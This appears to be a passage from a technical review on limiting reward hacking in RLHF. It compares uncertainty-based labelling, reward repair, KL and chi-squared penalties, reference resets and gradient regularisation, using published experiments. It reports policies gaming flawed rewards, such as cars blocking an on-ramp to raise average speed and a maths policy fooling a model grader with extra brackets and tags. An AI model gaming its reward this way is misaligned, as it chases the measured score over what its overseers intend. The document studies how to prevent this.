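*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that selecting queries by uncertainty often beats random selection in experiments, but warns that uncertainty alone may waste queries on parts of the problem that do not affect the policy. Together, the results suggest that random selection does about as well when the candidate pairs are few or already informative, when the ensemble members are too similar, or when the hardest pairs are mostly matters of taste. Random selection is better when labels cost less than the computation needed to select them. The large savings so far come from experiments with simulated labels and many new responses to choose from.

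### Errors that no member disputes

Selecting pairs by disagreement can also miss errors that all ensemble members share, and more accurate labels would not fix this. If every member overrates lists to the same degree, their predictions agree, so the pairs that would expose the error are not selected for labelling. If 5% of candidate pairs would expose it, a random batch of 1,000 would contain about 50 of them, within the range of 20 to 100 that InternLM2's developers found enough to correct a known exploit. A batch of the 1,000 most disputed pairs might contain none. Reserving a fifth of the labels for random pairs would add about ten pairs that expose the error, and the random pairs would also give an unbiased estimate of how often the reward model is wrong.

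Double Thompson sampling offers some protection against errors that all the heads share. If every head scores the same response highest, the method still sends that response to the labeller, paired with a random alternative, so the label can contradict the heads.

Another option is to choose pairs by which policy produced each response. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a hand-written reward function and learns a correction to it. Each round trains a policy on the corrected reward, then collects preferences between its behaviour and that of a fixed reference policy. If the trained policy has found an exploit, the reference policy probably doesn't use it, so the comparison exposes the exploit even if no model is uncertain about it.

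One task is to control self-driving cars on a motorway. The original reward is the average speed of traffic, and the trained policy raises it by blocking the on-ramp so that other cars can't join. Suppose the reward function gives this behaviour 10 points and normal merging 8, but the labeller prefers normal merging. The ordinary preference loss can correct the ranking by raising the score for merging or lowering the score for blocking. Raising the score for merging is risky because it may also reward mediocre habits of the reference policy.

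The team therefore add two penalties to the loss. The first discourages any correction to pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly. The second discourages corrections to the preferred behaviour in pairs that the original reward ranks wrongly, so the change falls mainly on the rejected behaviour. Both penalties fade over the rounds, in case the original reward was wrong in other ways.

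The experiments covered traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and a simple grid world, with simulated preferences and three runs per method. One baseline, online RLHF, learned a reward from scratch with an ensemble and collected preferences on the pairs where its predictions were most uncertain. After two updates, the repaired reward gave better policies than every baseline on three of the four tasks, and online RLHF did equally well on traffic. By the end, the repair method matched or beat all the baselines on every task.

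The repair method has one advantage over online RLHF because it starts with a hand-written reward. A second baseline shared that advantage, since it also learned a correction to the original reward, but it requested preferences on the most uncertain pairs of the current policy's own behaviour. Even when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave this baseline their new loss, it needed more preferences than their method on every task except traffic. This suggests that the contrast with the reference policy was more useful than uncertainty. The method matched or beat the baselines even when the reference policy had random weights.

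These are control problems with explicit reward functions, and the experiments do not show whether the same correction would work on a language reward model with billions of parameters. Longer training on the repaired rewards left performance the same or better on traffic and lockdowns, but eventually made the policy worse on insulin dosing.

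## Limiting how far the policy moves instead of repairing the reward model

Ensembles, adversarial examples and fresh labels are all meant to make the reward more accurate. The simplest alternative leaves the reward model's errors in place and uses a KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. The penalty needs no new labels or second reward model, only a copy of the starting policy for comparison, and most training code already includes it. A remedy that requires more labels or computation is therefore worth using only if it outperforms a well-tuned KL penalty, not just unrestricted optimisation.

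### How the penalty weakens a scoring error

The penalised reward for a response is r(x, y) − λ·log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. At the optimum this quantity is the same for every response to a prompt, because otherwise the policy could gain by moving probability from a response with a low value to one with a high value. Solving for π gives

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best penalised policy thus keeps the original probabilities but tilts them towards high scores, and a small λ makes the tilt steep.

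Suppose the starting policy gives responses A and B equally often. A is truly worth 1.0 and B only 0.5, but the reward model overrates B by a full point and scores it 1.5:

| λ | Share of B, correct scores | Share of B, wrong scores | True reward, correct scores | True reward, wrong scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 48% | 52% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 38% | 62% | 0.81 | 0.69 |
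| 0.1 | 1% | 99% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

At λ = 0.1, the reward model's error determines which response the policy gives. At λ = 5, the error has little effect, but the reward model's correct scores also do little to improve the policy.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* derives the general form of this effect. Optimising a policy for a flawed reward instead of the true one multiplies each response's probability by e^(error/λ), before rescaling. For an error of one point, this factor is 7.4 at λ = 0.5, 55 at λ = 0.25 and 22,000 at λ = 0.1. An error that is the same for all responses to a prompt cancels out in the rescaling, so only differences in error do harm.

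The loss in true reward can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ, although it is bounded if true reward has a limited range. In the example above, the loss levels off at 0.5, the difference in true reward between the two responses. The exponential describes how suddenly an error can come to dominate the policy as the penalty weakens. The worst-case bound behind the paper's ensemble theorem multiplies the typical error by up to e^(2M/λ)/λ, where M is the largest possible score. With M = 5, this factor is about 22,000 at λ = 1 and 970 million at λ = 0.5, which makes the bound far too large to predict the loss in a real training run.

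### A penalty that acts like early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size at several penalty strengths. At any given KL distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same whatever the strength. A stronger penalty affected the gold score only by making the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much like stopping the run sooner. But it raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold, so they left the penalty out of their other reinforcement learning experiments.

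They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training run. They also could not explain why PPO's own limit on the size of each update seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty on distance from the starting policy.

If the penalty works like early stopping, a developer still has to know where to stop. The reward model's score does not show where true quality peaks, so choosing λ requires an independent measure of quality. Improving the reward model can change how true quality rises and falls as the policy moves, which is why ensembles in the 2023 simulated test needed a KL penalty of only 0.01, while a single model needed 0.2.

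However, stopping ordinary training at the right point can work better than using an ensemble. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared nine training methods on a half-billion-parameter policy, all without an explicit KL penalty. They report each method's highest gold score during training, which assumes the run is stopped at the best moment. Plain PPO peaked at 1.20, and GRPO, a variant that compares each response's score with the average for its prompt, peaked at 1.27. Averaging an ensemble gave 0.94, and penalising disagreement among its members gave 1.00. These peak scores don't measure the ensembles' main advantage, which is that they may do less damage when nobody knows when to stop.

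### Why KL distance is a poor measure of danger

KL divergence doesn't depend on what the responses say. Suppose the starting policy opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and training raises that to 100% without changing anything else. The divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. If training instead raises the share of answers containing dangerous medical advice from 0.1% to 5%, the divergence is only 0.15 nats, about a thirtieth as much. A limit strict enough to prevent the second change would also rule out many harmless changes of style.

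Gao and colleagues make the same point more generally. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold score, while a very small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

There is also evidence that much of the KL distance added by reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't increase reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* uses only samples from the starting model to estimate the highest reward that any method could reach at each KL distance. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-n sampling came close to this limit. PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well below it at every distance tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. Two policies at the same KL distance can therefore have undergone very different amounts of optimisation.

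KL distance is least informative when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because the high-scoring but useless policies that Kwa and colleagues described can be very close to the starting policy.

### Chi-squared regularisation

One way to address these problems is to measure distance differently. The ratio π/π₀ is how many times as probable a response has become. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's responses. Chi-squared divergence depends on the average of the ratio itself, so it grows much faster when a policy makes rare responses common. A response that has become 1,000 times as probable counts as 1,000 in that average, but only 6.9 in the average logarithm.

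Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the average ratio is the quantity that matters, because it shows how well a reward model's accuracy carries over from the starting policy to a new one. By a standard inequality,

average error on the new policy ≤ typical error on the starting policy × √(average ratio),

where the typical error is the root mean square. Imagine a reward model that scores everything correctly except one response, which it overrates by ten points. The starting policy gives that response once in 10,000 times, so the typical error is only 0.1. If training raises its share to 10%, the average error becomes 1.0. The KL divergence is a modest 0.6 nats, but the average ratio is 101, and the inequality correctly warns of an error of up to 1.0.

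The method adds a chi-squared term to the usual KL penalty. This changes how far the best penalised policy can raise the probability of any one response. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the limits are:

| λ | KL penalty alone: e^(1/λ) | KL plus chi-squared: 1 + 1/λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 3 times |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 11 times |
| 0.05 | 485 million times | 21 times |

At λ = 0.05, a one-in-a-million response that scores a full point above all others would make up more than 99% of the output under a KL penalty alone. With the added term, it could appear at most 21 times in a million. The same limit applies to a rare response whose high score is correct.

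Huang and colleagues build this limit into DPO with a one-line change. DPO computes a response's implicit reward from log z, where z is the ratio π/π₀, and their version, χPO, uses z + log z. They prove that χPO comes close to the quality of any policy that the preference data cover well. The number of comparisons it needs grows in proportion to that policy's average ratio to π₀, whereas DPO may need data that cover every policy it could end up with.

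The proof assumes that both responses in each pair come from the starting policy, which was not true of the dialogue data in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. It also assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and defines true quality as the reward behind those labels, so a consistent mistake by labellers counts as correct. The best λ depends on quantities that a developer can't observe.

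*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends the theory to a whole family of distance measures that includes KL, and describes the chi-squared mixture as a stronger regulariser. Whether it produces better language models is less settled. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, tested it on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using a gold reward model to judge summaries. At the weakest penalty, 0.01, χPO was the only earlier method that avoided overoptimisation. Results on other tasks were mixed:

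| Method | Anthropic dialogue, GPT-4 win rate | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| Importance sampling | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

The last row shows their own method, another kind of constraint. It gives each preference pair a capped weight based on how much more probable the two responses are under the current policy than under the starting policy. As the policy moves away from the responses in the dataset, the weights shrink and training nearly stops. In the summarisation test, this happened at about 30 nats, without anyone choosing a stopping point.

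Evidence from robotics suggests that chi-squared regularisation may work mostly by being stricter. In Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, a simulated robot starts from a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. At each step, a planner generates 256 variations on the movement that this policy suggests, scores them with a reward model learned from preferences, and carries out a weighted average. Suppose the planner knows only σ, the spread of the reward model's errors across the variations. The true gain it can guarantee is then

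apparent gain − σ · √(chi-squared distance moved),

and they prove that weights from a chi-squared penalty, set to the right strength, make this guarantee as large as possible. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores themselves, the best guarantee comes from not favouring any movement.

In their simulations, however, chi-squared and KL-style weights gave similar true returns when they shifted the planner equally far. The chi-squared weights helped mainly because they shifted it less. The simulations may understate the value of chi-squared weights for language models, because with 256 variations no movement can become more than 256 times as likely, so the planner never reaches the very large ratios at which the two penalties differ most.

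### Moving the reference point and avoiding sharp peaks

A fixed reference policy limits good changes as well as bad ones. Reference resets relax this limit by periodically replacing the reference with the current policy. The policy keeps what it has learned, whereas Wolf and colleagues restarted it from the original model in each round of their iterated runs.

On paper, resets achieve nothing that a weaker penalty would not. After one full stage of optimisation, the policy is proportional to π₀·e^(r/λ). A second stage that starts from there multiplies by e^(r/λ) again, which gives π₀·e^(2r/λ), the result of a single stage with half the penalty. But Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that no fixed penalty matched the resets when they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model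 to summarise Reddit posts. These are the shares of summaries that a gold model preferred to a reference summary:

| Policy | Before training | GRPO, fixed KL penalty | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Their explanation is that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the reward, where a slight change in the policy makes the score drop. After each reset, the gradient (the slope that training follows) was steep at first and flattened once the reward had stopped rising. As it flattened, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses. Continuing to train after the reward has stalled may therefore move the policy to flatter regions, where the scores are more trustworthy.

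Gradient regularisation aims for such regions by subtracting a multiple of the squared gradient from the reward. To limit the extra computation, the method estimates the effect of this penalty from the gradients at the current weights and at slightly shifted weights, using the same responses for both. In one experiment, this increased the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

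The clearest test used grade-school mathematics problems. In one version a program checked the answers. In the other, a small language model graded them, and a policy could fool it with extra brackets and formatting tags. The table gives true accuracy on test problems:

| Training | 0.5B policy, program | 1.5B policy, program | 0.5B policy, model as judge | 1.5B policy, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
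| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No constraint | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty prevented the larger policy's near-total collapse with the unreliable judge, but it lowered the smaller policy's score by eight points with the reliable program. These results are consistent with Ackermann and colleagues' account that some recent developers have dropped the penalty for tasks with checkable answers, while others keep it for stability.

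Gradient regularisation also beat a KL penalty on general instructions, with a win rate of 59.2% compared with 52.8% for a 3-billion-parameter policy. The same model supplied the preference labels and judged the results, so this comparison would not reveal that model's biases. When the reward model was most accurate, resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation.

The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and text fits neither assumption well. The method also doesn't protect against reward model errors that are broad and flat. A reward model that overrates long answers of every kind might create a wide plateau of undeserved reward, and the method's preference for flat regions could steer the policy onto it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this risk, although they did not see it in their experiments.

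### Whether early caution makes later hacking worse

Many developers train in two stages, first offline on a fixed set of preferences and then online against a reward model. One might expect a policy that stays close to its starting point in the first stage to be safer in the second. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report the opposite. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by DPO with three penalty strengths, then trained each version online against three small reward models while tracking its accuracy on mathematics problems. Their measure of reward-hacking damage rose with the strength of the offline penalty:

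| Offline penalty | Damage |
|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 |

They suggest that a strong penalty narrows the range of responses, leaving the policy fewer ways to genuinely improve in the second stage. The idea is plausible, but the experiment gives it little support.

The online penalty was also proportional to the offline one, so the most cautious policy differed from the others in both stages, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. With only three settings, the damage would rise in this order by chance one time in six, so the reported significance level of below 5% can't be right. The experiment also has no repeated runs to show how much the figures vary.

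The measurements also contradict the proposed mechanism. Before online training, the three policies' outputs were almost equally varied, with entropies of about 0.81 to 0.82. The most cautious policy's output became slightly more varied during online training. A proposition in the paper states that a stronger penalty reduces entropy, but the proof in the appendix concludes that entropy does not fall as the penalty grows.

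The damage measure may be the biggest problem. It divides the proxy reward and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the second from the first, and adds up only the positive differences. In the run with the weakest penalty, the difference fell to about −3 million. This would happen if the first batch contained no correct answers, because the formula would then divide by about 0.0000001. A later accuracy of 36% would count as 3 million. Any correct answer would then have hidden any reward hacking, and the run would have looked safe. Sahoo and colleagues call for a broader study with more penalty strengths and model families. That study would also need to hold the online penalty fixed and report the unscaled rewards.

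### Limiting the damage or removing its cause

The main objection to constraints is that they leave the policy with the wrong goal. Wang and colleagues argue that staying near a reference policy can be useful, but that it suppresses valuable improvements and obscures the question of what the policy should be optimising. Their method instead changes the reward by adding a bonus to high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives, which keeps the policy from producing only the response the reward model scores highest. The method reached a peak gold score of 1.43, against 1.27 for plain GRPO.

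Even so, they use KL distance to decide how far to distrust the reward model, and increase the bonus as the policy drifts. They justify this with another inequality. For any positive number c,

average error on the new policy ≤ (KL + B)/c,

where B depends on c and on the errors the reward model makes on the starting policy's responses. If those errors are not heavy-tailed, limiting KL limits the average error, whatever its cause.

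The best argument for a KL penalty is that it limits the effect of errors even when they go undetected. An ensemble can penalise only errors on which its members disagree, and a new label helps only if the labeller notices the fault. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, a shared error of 0.12 points could have raised the share of dialogue answers written as lists from 8% to half with a KL penalty of 0.05, but only to about 10% with a penalty of 0.5. The larger penalty would have worked even if nobody knew that the reward models favoured lists, but it would have limited the spread of a real improvement worth 0.12 points just as much.

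The protection also depends on how good the starting policy is. If that policy already flatters its users, keeping the trained policy close to it preserves the flattery.

Bakshi and Bose compared constraints with repairs on one robot task, opening a drawer. "Hard search" means putting nearly all the weight on the movements that the reward model scores highest. Except where the table says otherwise, the reward models learned from 500 simulated labels:

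| Method | True return | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy, no search | 898 | 10 of 10 |
| Hard search, one reward model | 504 | 11 of 20 |
| Hard search, ensemble with disagreement penalty | 801 | 10 of 10 |
| Search with a calibrated chi-squared limit | 840 | 50 of 50 |
| Hard search, half the labels on the planner's own movements | 834 | 8 of 10 |
| The same labels, plus ensemble with disagreement penalty | 975 | 10 of 10 |
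| Hard search with the true reward | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |

The calibrated limit was the safest single remedy. It kept most of the imitation policy's return but did not improve on it. Searching was worthwhile only with both better labels and a cautious ensemble.

Setting the limit required extra labels. Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 pairs of the planner's proposed movements by their true return and counted how often the reward model's ranking matched. If it matched no more often than chance, the planner did not search at all. This happened with a reward model trained on 300 comparisons by a person. The model matched 97% of held-out labels, but the drawer never opened when the planner searched hard. With the calibrated limit, the drawer opened every time.

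The result depended on who ranked the 100 pairs. When the person who had labelled the training data ranked them instead, the rule overestimated the reward model's reliability, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. Using a second person's rankings brought this back to 10 of 10, as did correcting for the many pairs that the first person had called ties.
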